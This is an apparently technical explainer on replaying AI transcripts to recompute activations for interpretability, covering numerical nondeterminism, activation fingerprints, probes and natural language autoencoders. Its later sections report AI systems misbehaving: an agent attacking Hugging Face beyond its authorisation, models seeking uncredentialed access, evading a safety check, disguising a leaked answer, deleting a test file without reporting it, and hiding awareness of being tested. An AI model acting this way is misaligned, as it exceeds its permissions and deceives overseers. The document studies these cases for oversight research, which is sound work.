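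A server that reuses part of a prompt from its prefix cache computes no new activations for those tokens, so it is safest to turn the cache off when replaying a transcript. Servers also combine several requests in one batch and split long prompts into chunks, so software that captures activations has to sort the resulting vectors by transcript and work out each one's position in the full sequence.

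### When to capture activations during generation

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, dealt with these problems when it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret.

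Goodfire collected activations by replay rather than while the model was writing. It prepared the responses in advance and ran them through the model in prefill, which is considerably faster per token than decode. Skipping decode also simplified the engineering because Goodfire didn't need CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up decode but make it hard to attach capture code.

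Goodfire modified SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM, and split the model across eight GPUs. It read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so each vector was already complete. To keep the model from waiting for the disk, the software first copied each vector to spare GPU memory, and separate processes then moved it to main memory and on to storage.

Goodfire reports a rate of 14,000 tokens per second for each machine with eight GPUs. Ten machines would need

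3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or about six hours. At 100 tokens per second the job would have taken nearly a year. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB, whereas the token IDs would fit in 12 GB.

Goodfire's harvest is therefore a strong argument for replay, even for someone who knows beforehand which layer they want. It also weakens part of DMI's case for capturing activations during decode, which is that research on reasoning, uncertainty and failures depends on how internal states develop while a model is writing. Replaying the finished response recovers those states too, up to rounding.

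Live access is necessary to change what the model writes next. Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking in the middle of its reasoning by turning up or down the features it had found as the text appeared. A replay cannot do this because the text is already fixed. Someone can change an activation during a replay and see how the probabilities shift, but they have to let the model generate again to find out what it would have written instead.

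Monitoring has the same requirement. One of Ko and colleagues' examples is a probe for agents that reads the residual stream at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. It estimates the probability that the next action will follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool result. If the estimate is high, the harness can block the action. A replay would come too late to prevent it.

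Live capture also makes sense when part of the computation would otherwise be lost, as with the internal states of a draft head or a model whose weights change during a response. If a study depends on the exact numbers from the original run, only live capture is certain to preserve them.

Capturing activations live can also take less compute if the model has to generate the text anyway and the researcher needs only one layer at a few positions, since it avoids a second pass. The overhead grows with the amount captured, and Ko and colleagues advise keeping the number of hooks small. A developer can combine the two methods by running a small probe live and logging the exact tokens of every call. If the probe flags a call, or misses a problem that a person finds later, an investigator can replay the call and examine the layers that the probe did not read.

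## How closely replayed activations match the original ones

Even with the right tokens and weights, a replay produces slightly different activations from the original run, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the two runs usually add numbers in a different order. These differences tend to stay small as long as the replay uses the original tokens. If the model generates a new response instead, rounding can change the text.

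### Regenerating a response or replaying it

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a model that answered the same question identically up to a certain word. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Both runs used greedy decoding, so they picked different words, and every later token was computed from different text.

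The team ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. With the 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the least stable accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

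These figures are standard deviations across the setups, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores was wider. A standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across 12 values implies a gap of at least 17 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, which makes its scores noisy. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, but more than 90% of its responses diverged between setups.

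A replay avoids this because it doesn't choose any tokens. If the original response said "know", the replay puts "know" into the sequence even where its own arithmetic slightly favours "have", and the next position is computed from the same text as before. The result is

replayed h(t) = original h(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a rounding error. Errors at earlier positions do affect later ones through the attention keys and values, but the words stay the same.

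### Why the order of additions changes the result

BF16 stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only numbers that are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Yuan and colleagues give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1

In the first line, the small numbers together exceed half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up. In the second, rounding removes each small number as it is added. Both orders give the same result here with 32-bit numbers (FP32), which have 23 binary digits after the leading one, but other FP32 sums can depend on the order.

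A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a GPU splits every such sum into parts. Anything that changes how a sum is split can change the rounding.

Batch size can affect how closely replayed activations match the originals, because a kernel (a small GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) may divide its work differently for large and small batches. Thinking Machines' post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), names changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, as the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from the same post in which 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one input produced 80 different outputs. Ordinary logs don't show which other requests were in a batch, so a researcher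 usually can't recreate the batch.

When an operator splits a model across several GPUs, the number of GPUs can affect how closely the replayed activations match the originals. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then combine their parts. Two GPUs might add eight products as two groups of four, while four GPUs would add them as four groups of two. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four GPUs tended to produce more variation than two. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that different types of GPU use different instructions for the same operation. Attention kernels also differ in how they divide a long sequence into blocks.

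Prefill and decode can produce different activations even on the same GPU with the same program. Decode multiplies each weight matrix by the vector of one new token, while a replay multiplies it by the vectors of all tokens together, often with a different kernel. In *Outputs change if re-using KVCache (past_key_values) for model.forward and generation*, a Hugging Face forum user tested a similar case. The user compared processing a prompt and response in one pass with processing the prompt first and then reusing its cache in a second pass. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 13,086 of 75,776 numbers in the keys (17%) differed. First-layer keys depend only on a token and its position, so they would have matched in exact arithmetic. However, the count includes differences in the last digit, and the discussion didn't settle the cause.

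The size of these effects depends on numerical precision. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP32, the share of responses that diverged on the 500 problems fell from over 90% to 2.2%. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the model uses it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.

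Using LayerCast would make repeated replays agree with each other, but they wouldn't match an original BF16 run because they wouldn't reproduce its rounding errors. FP32 is useful for finding out whether a result depends on rounding, while BF16 with the original software is better for getting close to the original numbers.

### How large the differences are

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) made almost exactly the comparison needed to judge replay. They had models generate responses one token at a time, then ran each finished text through the same model in a single pass and compared the final-layer vectors from the two runs.

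At the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, 91.5% of activation values had the same exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number) in the original run and the replay. Among the 128 largest values in each vector, the share was 99.5%. Almost all of the most extreme mismatches were in the half of the values closest to zero, where large values had nearly cancelled and left mostly rounding error. Values close to zero add little to a probe's score, so these mismatches are less serious than they look. Errors grew only moderately with token position.

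Changing the hardware made little difference to the worst cases. The two runs disagreed on at most 16 of the 128 largest values when an A100 both generated and checked the text, and on at most 19 when a different type of GPU did the checking. Much of the error may therefore come from switching from token-by-token decoding to a single pass, and a replay on the original type of GPU will not necessarily be much closer.

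Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect on token choice to check whether a company that hosts an open model is running the version it advertises. vLLM samples by adding random noise to the logits and picking the token with the highest total, so someone who knows the seed can recompute the noise. The team generated text in several setups, ran it through a reference setup with one H200 GPU, and counted how often the reference would have picked the same token.

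| Setup that generated the text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (same as the reference) | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| vLLM, one A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| vLLM, four H200s | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hugging Face's library, one H200 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| vLLM, attention cache compressed to 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| vLLM, weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |

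Replay works with a 99% token match, but regeneration rarely reproduces a long response exactly. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a regenerated response of 500 tokens would be identical to the original less than 1% of the time. In a replay of the same response, rounding could make another token score higher than the recorded one at about five positions, but the replay keeps the recorded token at each of them.

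Individual tokens can still show large gaps. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures them in reinforcement learning, between the server's generation of a response and the trainer's later pass over the same tokens. For each token it computes

δ(t) = log p(token t, training pass) − log p(token t, generation)

When two passes use identical weights and preceding tokens, δ, the difference between the log-probabilities they give a token, should be zero. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers", δ was close to zero for most words. It was larger at "that", where the training software gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by a line break. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the average δ was small, but the largest in a batch could be near 1.0, which means that one pass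 gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

### Making the arithmetic match exactly

Batch-invariant kernels always add the terms of a sum in the same order, however many requests the server is processing. Thinking Machines published a set of them with its post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They are slower than ordinary kernels. A discussion of the post on OpenAI's forum, under the same title, cites a test that took 42 seconds with deterministic kernels and 26 seconds with vLLM's defaults.

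The work on training-inference mismatch uses such kernels in VeXact, a program that generates text with the same model code as the training software. The log-probabilities from generation and training then match bit for bit. In one experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of AIME problems solved fell from 0.293 to 0.067 during training with ordinary vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact. Only the generation software differed, so the mismatch alone was enough to make training fail.

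The same mismatch would not necessarily ruin a replay, which makes one pass and doesn't change the weights. Training uses the slightly wrong probabilities to update the weights, generates new text with the updated model, and repeats this hundreds of times, so small errors can build up.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a similar run by the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, a training program. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on school-level maths problems and checked every kernel call in the forward pass to make sure that both programs returned identical bits. Where vLLM combines several operations into one kernel, they used that kernel in TorchTitan too. The measured divergence between the two programs was 0.0 throughout. Over 100 steps, the model reached a higher reward than in a run with different kernels.

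Rounding differences between generation and a later pass are therefore avoidable. But the run with matching arithmetic was 2.4 times slower than one without it. It also used one small model on one machine, without the compilation that normally speeds up vLLM. According to vLLM, even a small change to either program's model code would break the match.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even with batch-invariant kernels, results depend on how many GPUs share a model, which often differs between servers and training machines. They propose kernels that give identical results for any number of GPUs. Different types of GPU can still give different results.

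These methods can produce an exact replay only if the original server used them. A developer who expects investigations could use batch-invariant kernels for evaluations, where speed matters less, and ordinary ones for everyday traffic.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to replay because its routers turn small differences into larger ones. Suppose a router selects the eight highest-scoring experts for a token. If the eighth scores 0.0502 and the ninth 0.0501, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can swap their ranks, so the layer adds the output of a different expert.

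The swapped expert usually has one of the smallest weights among the eight, so the layer's output may not change much. But the change can be far larger than the rounding error that caused it, and it affects every later layer and, through attention, later tokens. Each token also passes through many routers. If each of 40 layers had a 0.1% chance of a swap, about 4% of tokens would go through at least one different expert.

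Karvonen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model in their table, was also the only model whose match rate fell noticeably when they changed the GPU or the software. It matched less often on Hugging Face's library with uncompressed weights than on vLLM with a compressed attention cache, a difference they considered too large to be harmless noise. They tested only one such model and didn't measure how much of the difference came from routing. Still, because TransformerBridge and nnsight run Hugging Face's code, a tool built on vLLM is probably the safer choice for replaying a mixture-of-experts model that vLLM served.

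Routing can also depend on other people's requests. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process at once, and a token may then go to a different expert because other requests in the batch have filled the first one. In that case the tokens and weights no longer determine the activations:

h(t) = f(weights, tokens 1…t, other requests in the batch)

An exact record of one call is then incomplete, and higher precision doesn't help.

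The most direct solution is to record which experts the model used, as AgentReplay's format allows, and have the replay send each token to the same ones. This would prevent the replay from switching experts and leave only ordinary rounding errors. AgentReplay has a different purpose, so it doesn't show how much closer the activations would get. Without a record of the choices, a researcher can look at the router scores at the tokens that matter. If the lowest-scoring selected expert is well above the highest-scoring unselected one, rounding is unlikely to have changed the choice, though a limit on the experts' capacity still could have.

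### Checking a replay against the original run

If the log includes the log-probability of each output token, the researcher can test the whole replay with the δ formula, using the replay in place of the training pass. A difference of zero is rarely achievable, so the test needs a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by running text from setups they knew to be correct through the same check and seeing how much the results varied. An investigator can do the same:

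1. Generate a few hundred ordinary responses with the original serving setup, or the closest one available, and log their log-probabilities.
2. Replay them and compute δ for every token.
3. For each response, note the average size of δ and its largest value, ignoring the sign.
4. Set limits that 99% of these responses stay within.
5. Replay the transcript under investigation and compare it with the limits.

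The average should use absolute differences, because positive and negative ones would cancel. The largest difference tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the ordinary responses should be about as long as the one under investigation. Changes other than rounding, such as folding part of the normalisation into the weights, should be switched off first if they affect the comparison.

When a transcript exceeds the limits, the positions of the differences suggest where to look.

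| Differences in log-probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small, with a few spikes where two tokens were nearly tied | Rounding |
| Large from the first output token | A missing system prompt, the wrong chat template or a missing adapter |
| Small at first, then large from one position onwards | A wrong or missing token at that position |
| Somewhat raised throughout | Compressed weights, or log-probabilities taken at another temperature |

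Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the companies with high scores used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

A matching log-probability is weak evidence of an accurate replay when the model was nearly certain of the token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a replay error changes the gap between their logits by 0.1. If they were tied, the log-probability changes by about 0.05. If the recorded token was ahead by 10, it changes by about 0.000005, which is too small to notice. Most tokens in the calculator reply "The answer is 408." may be this predictable, so a replay could pass the test despite an error. Log-probabilities also come from the end of the computation, so they are only an indirect check on the middle layers that many studies use.

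The last check is whether the researcher's conclusion survives the noise. For a probe that multiplies the activations by a vector p, a rounding error e changes the score by p · e. If p has length 1, the change can't be larger than the length of e. If e points in a random direction, a typical change is smaller:

typical change ≈ length of e / √d

where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and an error of length 1, the score would typically change by about 1/64, or 0.016. Real rounding errors may not be random in this sense, so it is worth measuring the effect directly by replaying the transcript several times with different batch sizes, another GPU type and FP32.

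Suppose a probe for deception counts any score above 1.0 as positive. If a token scores between 2.2 and 2.4 across these replays, rounding doesn't affect the classification. But if the scores range from 0.97 to 1.06, the original could have been on either side of the threshold, so that token's score is too uncertain to support a finding. An average over hundreds of tokens is usually more stable than a single token's score.

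### Activation fingerprints

A server can save a short summary of some activations while the model generates text. A researcher can later compute the same summary from a replay and compare the two, which checks the activations directly without storing them in full. These methods come from research on whether customers can trust a company to run the model they are paying for.

TOPLOC uses the 128 largest numbers in the final-layer vector at every 32nd token. It encodes their positions and values together as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, twice the size of a token ID. In Ong and colleagues' tests of different GPUs and attention kernels, correct runs differed in at most 28 of the 128 numbers, below their limit of 38. When they added a hidden system prompt, such as a short instruction to always praise tacos, at least 67 numbers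 differed.

A fingerprint of this kind could help someone reconstruct a prompt from an incomplete log, since a candidate without the right system prompt would probably not match it. It might not distinguish two candidates that differ only in the date. Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt or a model's weights are much harder to detect.

Activation-DiFR, one of Karvonen and colleagues' methods, multiplies the activation vector a by a random matrix P with only a few rows:

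f = P a

The server stores the short vector f as a fingerprint of the original activations. The researcher applies the same random projection P to the replayed activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar activations have similar fingerprints. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUROC above 0.999 (the chance that a random faulty sample scores higher than a random correct one). The team's other method, which uses only the chosen tokens, needed about 300.

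Fingerprints are particularly useful for short replies, where log-probabilities provide little evidence. The server has to compute them during the original run, so they can't help with logs that were saved without them. They also can't prove that the model wrote the text because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, someone could write any text, run it through the model and save valid fingerprints. The log therefore has to record where the prompt ended.

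## What can be read from replayed activations

A faithful replay gives a researcher thousands of vectors, and it takes another tool to turn them into statements about the model. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies an activation h by a vector p and adds a number b:

score = p · h + b

Training on labelled examples sets p and b. A logistic regression probe converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). If the probe also classifies new examples correctly, the activations at that layer and position contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

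### Present, used and intended

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to keep a folder, and the agent deletes it anyway. A researcher replays the model call with a probe for whether the user has forbidden an action, and the probe gives a high score just before the delete command. The researcher might be tempted to make any of three claims from this score.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
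| The information was present | The activation depends on whether the user forbade the deletion | The probe works on new examples |
| The agent used the information | The agent's next action depended on it | Changing the information changes the action |
| The agent defied the user on purpose | The agent pursued a goal and treated the ban as an obstacle | Evidence of use, and behaviour that fits the same goal in other situations |

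The probe supports only the claim that the information was present. Its presence is often unsurprising, because the model computes every activation from its tokens, and the ban was among them. A reading is more informative if the text doesn't state the property, or if the reading shows at which point the model was processing it.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a real case. During a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face might be outside its task and unauthorised, and then continued. Showing that a model represented a limit doesn't explain why the model crossed it. The agent's reasoning could naturally be read as evidence that it knew it shouldn't attack but cared more about succeeding, but if it had stopped, people could have used the same reasoning as evidence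 that it understood the limit and respected it.

### A probe that does the arithmetic itself

The model in the post was a very small transformer, with three layers and 599,296 parameters, that the author had trained to add three-digit numbers. Addition is convenient for studying probes because the correct digits and carries are known for every example. On new problems, linear probes read each digit of the answer perfectly at the position just before the model wrote it, and read the carries almost perfectly.

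A linear probe could read a carry even from a model that never computed one. In 357 + 268, the units digits are 7 and 8, which add up to 15, so there is a carry. Suppose an activation contains the two units digits as separate numbers, x and y. A probe can give both a weight of 1 and subtract 9.5:

score = x + y − 9.5

The probe's score is 5.5 for the digits 7 and 8, and −1.5 for 3 and 5. It is positive exactly when there is a carry, but the probe itself added the digits. The model might have added them in the same way or found the answer by another method.

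To test what the model used to reach its answers, the study copied activations from one addition problem into another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It fixed each proposed mechanism before testing it on new problems. Some mechanisms passed, but others failed even though they had fitted the examples that suggested them.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* reports no success rates for these tests and no variable that the probes could read but the model ignored. It is evidence that a convincing account of an activation can be wrong, but weaker evidence of how often models ignore information that probes can read.

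### Detecting deception in a game

It can be unclear even what property a deception probe detects. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game of that name. Five crewmates and two impostors move around a spaceship. The crewmates try to complete tasks and vote out the impostors, who try to kill them without being identified. The prompts explain the rules but include no examples of deception. At each step, a model summarises its memory, writes its thinking and chooses an action, such as moving or speaking.

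The team ran 400 games with Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 and published the full logs. They then trained a probe on a separate dataset, RepEng, which includes instructions to pretend to be a dishonest model. The probe read Phi-4's residual stream after layer 20 of 40, at the last ten tokens of each text. GPT-4o-mini labelled the game steps as deceptive or not.

The team ran the logged steps through Phi-4 with different amounts of context. The table gives the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scored a randomly chosen deceptive step above a randomly chosen non-deceptive one.

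| Text that Phi-4 processed | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Action and thinking | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Action, thinking and user prompt | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Action, thinking, user prompt and system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

About 77% of all actions are not speech. The low score for actions alone makes sense, since a move from one room to another is weak evidence of whether a player is deceiving anyone.

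Only the bottom row comes close to a faithful replay. The other rows leave out part of the input, so Phi-4 processed text that no player had received in that form. The log format also complicates replay, because the sample log stores a response's action, memory and thinking as separate fields, in a different order from the one the prompt asked for. If Llama wrote a step, the replay produces Phi-4's activations as it reads that step, rather than the activations of the model that wrote it.

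In the bottom row, the prompt also includes the player's role. The sample system prompt for an impostor contains the phrase "You are an Impostor" near the beginning and ends with a list of both impostors. A program that searched for that phrase could separate impostors from crewmates perfectly without using activations.

The labels are closely tied to the role as well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe the deception label as highly correlated with being an impostor, and GPT-4o-mini knew each player's role when it assigned the labels. A probe that detected only the role could therefore appear to detect deception. Suppose the logs contained 250 crewmate steps, none of them deceptive, and 100 impostor steps, of which 80 were deceptive. A role detector would give every impostor step the same high score and every crewmate step the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for deception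 would be

(250 + 20 / 2) / 270 = 0.963

although it would have no idea which of the impostors' steps were deceptive.

The rest of the results suggest that the probe detects more than the stated role. Adding the user prompt slightly lowered the AUROC, even though the sample user prompt contains the player's note "Given that I am an Impostor". The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.984 on speech alone, where an impostor has reason to hide the role. But impostors may talk about different things from crewmates, for example by casting suspicion on others, and the team did not compare the probe with a text-only classifier.

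The probe failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers and no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest it failed because a model reading a false answer isn't trying to deceive anyone. When they gave Phi-4 the opening of a false answer about crossing one's eyes for too long, Phi-4 wrote that the eyes would get "tired and sore". The probe therefore doesn't simply detect false statements. It may detect either an intention to deceive or a situation that calls for it, such as an instruction to lie or a role in a game.

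Comparing impostors' truthful steps with their lying ones would help separate these possibilities, because the role would be the same in both. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so both kinds of step are available. The team reported a lower AUROC for lying (0.941) than for deception (0.996), but a role detector would also do worse on lying, since many impostor steps contain no lie.

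They acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons, such as detecting words associated with a role. Token scores also rose at harmless uses of words like "suspicion". The results clearly support the claim that Phi-4's middle layers contain information that separates impostors' steps from crewmates' steps in this game, but they don't show that Phi-4 used it to choose its actions.

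### Features that detected deception but did not change it

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, like the one Goodfire trained for Kimi K2 Thinking. One feature, labelled as the assistant promoting honesty, separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. Another, labelled as acts of deception, reached 0.851. A third, labelled as contexts involving deception and lying, reached only 0.182, which means it tended to be more active for crewmates. The team suggests that it may respond to discussion of deception rather than to deception itself. A feature's label summarises the texts that activate it most strongly, and can be misleading for other texts.

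The team then used the best features to steer Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. With small changes, the impostors played as before, and with larger ones they wrote nonsense. A feature can therefore be good at detecting a behaviour but useless for controlling it. Llama may still have used the information, since the method may have changed it in the wrong way or at the wrong place.

The team also trained probes on smaller samples of the same data, and these probes pointed in different directions but performed equally well. For example, if two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, a probe can use either one, and the two resulting vectors are at right angles. A successful probe therefore shows one way to separate the examples, but the model may use a different one.

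### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its training labels describe. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for may prefer a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built several for Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two models that begin as copies of the model under study:

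1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. It has the same layers as the model under study up to the one that h came from.

Training minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

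loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by comparing its estimate with h. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. Since the reconstructor receives only the explanation, the verbalizer has to put useful information about the activation into words.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

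FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean of h‖²

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations missed 20 to 40% of the variance.

This objective doesn't reward explanations for being true or readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team first trained the verbalizer on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then used a penalty during reinforcement learning to help keep its writing readable. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

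To produce the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ended, so the verbalizer began by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's thoughts. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Checking what the verbalizer writes

The explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one of the verbalizer's explanations cited a source that the text didn't mention. In the team's tests, claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But these tests cover only claims about the input, which can be checked against the text, so they don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's internal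 processing.

Some readings led to evidence that people could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote any, so the team suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

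In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the team had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model gave the correct answer without mentioning the tool's different result. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They also concluded that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, which a separate analysis of the model's features supported. An investigator who replayed only the answer token might have mistakenly reported a planned deception.

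The team also used the verbalizer to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbalizer explain them, and flagged the transcript if any explanation described a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

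Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check these readings against the truth, because a model's beliefs can't be observed. So they made three comparisons in which the model's awareness of being tested should differ. The method flagged transcripts from evaluations more often than transcripts from real use. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate of flagged transcripts, and steering it away lowered the rate. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

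These checks show that the measurement responds to something related to testing, but not that the model believes it is being tested. A model could represent a chemistry question as typical of an exam without representing itself as the one being examined, and making the question more realistic would weaken both representations. The grader was meant to exclude explanations that only described a task's format. It agreed with human graders in 97% of 186 cases, but that agreement shows only that it classified the explanations as people would.

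The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test at 0.1% of tokens, independently for each token, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts and sampling 500 would flag 39%. The method also missed some cases in which the model openly wrote about being tested, because none of the 50 sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. The team recommends using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions.

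Compute also limits how much of a transcript investigators can read. At about 500 tokens per explanation, reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require the verbalizer to write 5 million tokens. Investigators therefore have to select passages, and may miss something important in the rest.

### How Anthropic read transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is the most extensive published example of a developer applying these methods to its own model. Section 4.5 covers recorded transcripts from training and from employees' use of the model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it saved the activations during the original runs or recomputed them. The transcripts came from various early versions of the model, so they may not represent the final one.

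Anthropic first searched for problems using sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It recorded each feature's highest activation in a sample of training transcripts and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the results and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

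This filtering is needed because a 1% limit applied to many features produces many false alarms. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one limit. The published cases are therefore the most striking ones from a large search, and are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way.

For individual incidents, Anthropic combined the features with an activation verbalizer, the part of a natural language autoencoder that turns activations into text. The table describes six of these incidents.

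| What the model did | What the readings contained | What complicates the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for files with the grading criteria for its task | A feature for strategic manipulation | The commands already showed the search |
| Emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them | A feature for guilt and shame | The result was a valid solution to the task |
| Looked for login credentials that nobody had given it | Features for security risks and unsafe code | There was no clear evidence that it represented this as wrong |
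| Tried to get a blocked setting past a safety check | Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy | The verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate |
| Used an answer that it had seen by accident and disguised how precisely it knew it | Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion | Its written reasoning already discussed how to look plausible |
| Deleted a test file and didn't report it | Explanations about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens | The prompt mentioned a reward, and no feature for graders was active |

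An active feature doesn't necessarily show what a model intends. In the blocked setting, features for secrecy were active as the model wrote the workaround, though its text didn't mention concealment. The verbalizer's explanations described a legitimate task and a reasonable solution. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a judgement that this was wrong.

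The deleted test file raises the same question as the game of Among Us. The system prompt had said that most of the reward came from making certain tests pass, so an activation could contain information about a reward without the model acting on it. The explanations may therefore not reveal a hidden thought, even though the model never wrote about grading. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the model's awareness of grading affected the output.

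Missing features are also difficult to interpret. In the case of the accidental answer, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was an accident. In the case of the deleted file, no feature for graders was active, and Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder had failed to learn one. Both interpretations may be right, and the verbalizer's strong signal about graders supports the second. But a missing feature is convincing evidence that a concept is absent only if researchers know how reliably the autoencoder detects that concept when it is present.

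### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic also applied the verbalizer to simulated conversations that test the model's behaviour. It read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model starts its response. According to Anthropic, the model often stores information there that is relevant to what it will write, so a reading can reflect the coming response as well as the prompt. The prompt format adds the colon, so a log of messages might not contain it.

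After removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, Anthropic found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed some form of awareness, usually unmentioned in the text. In one case, a simulated customer of a credit union gave subtle signs of suicidal thoughts. The model responded as if the customer were real, but the verbalizer's explanations described a safety test.

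For comparison, Anthropic ran the method on 465 transcripts of real coding work by its employees. It found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The large difference suggests the method responds to something specific to the tests. But coding sessions rarely resemble the dramatic situations in the simulations, and Anthropic cautions that false readings could be more common in high-stakes conversations with real users.

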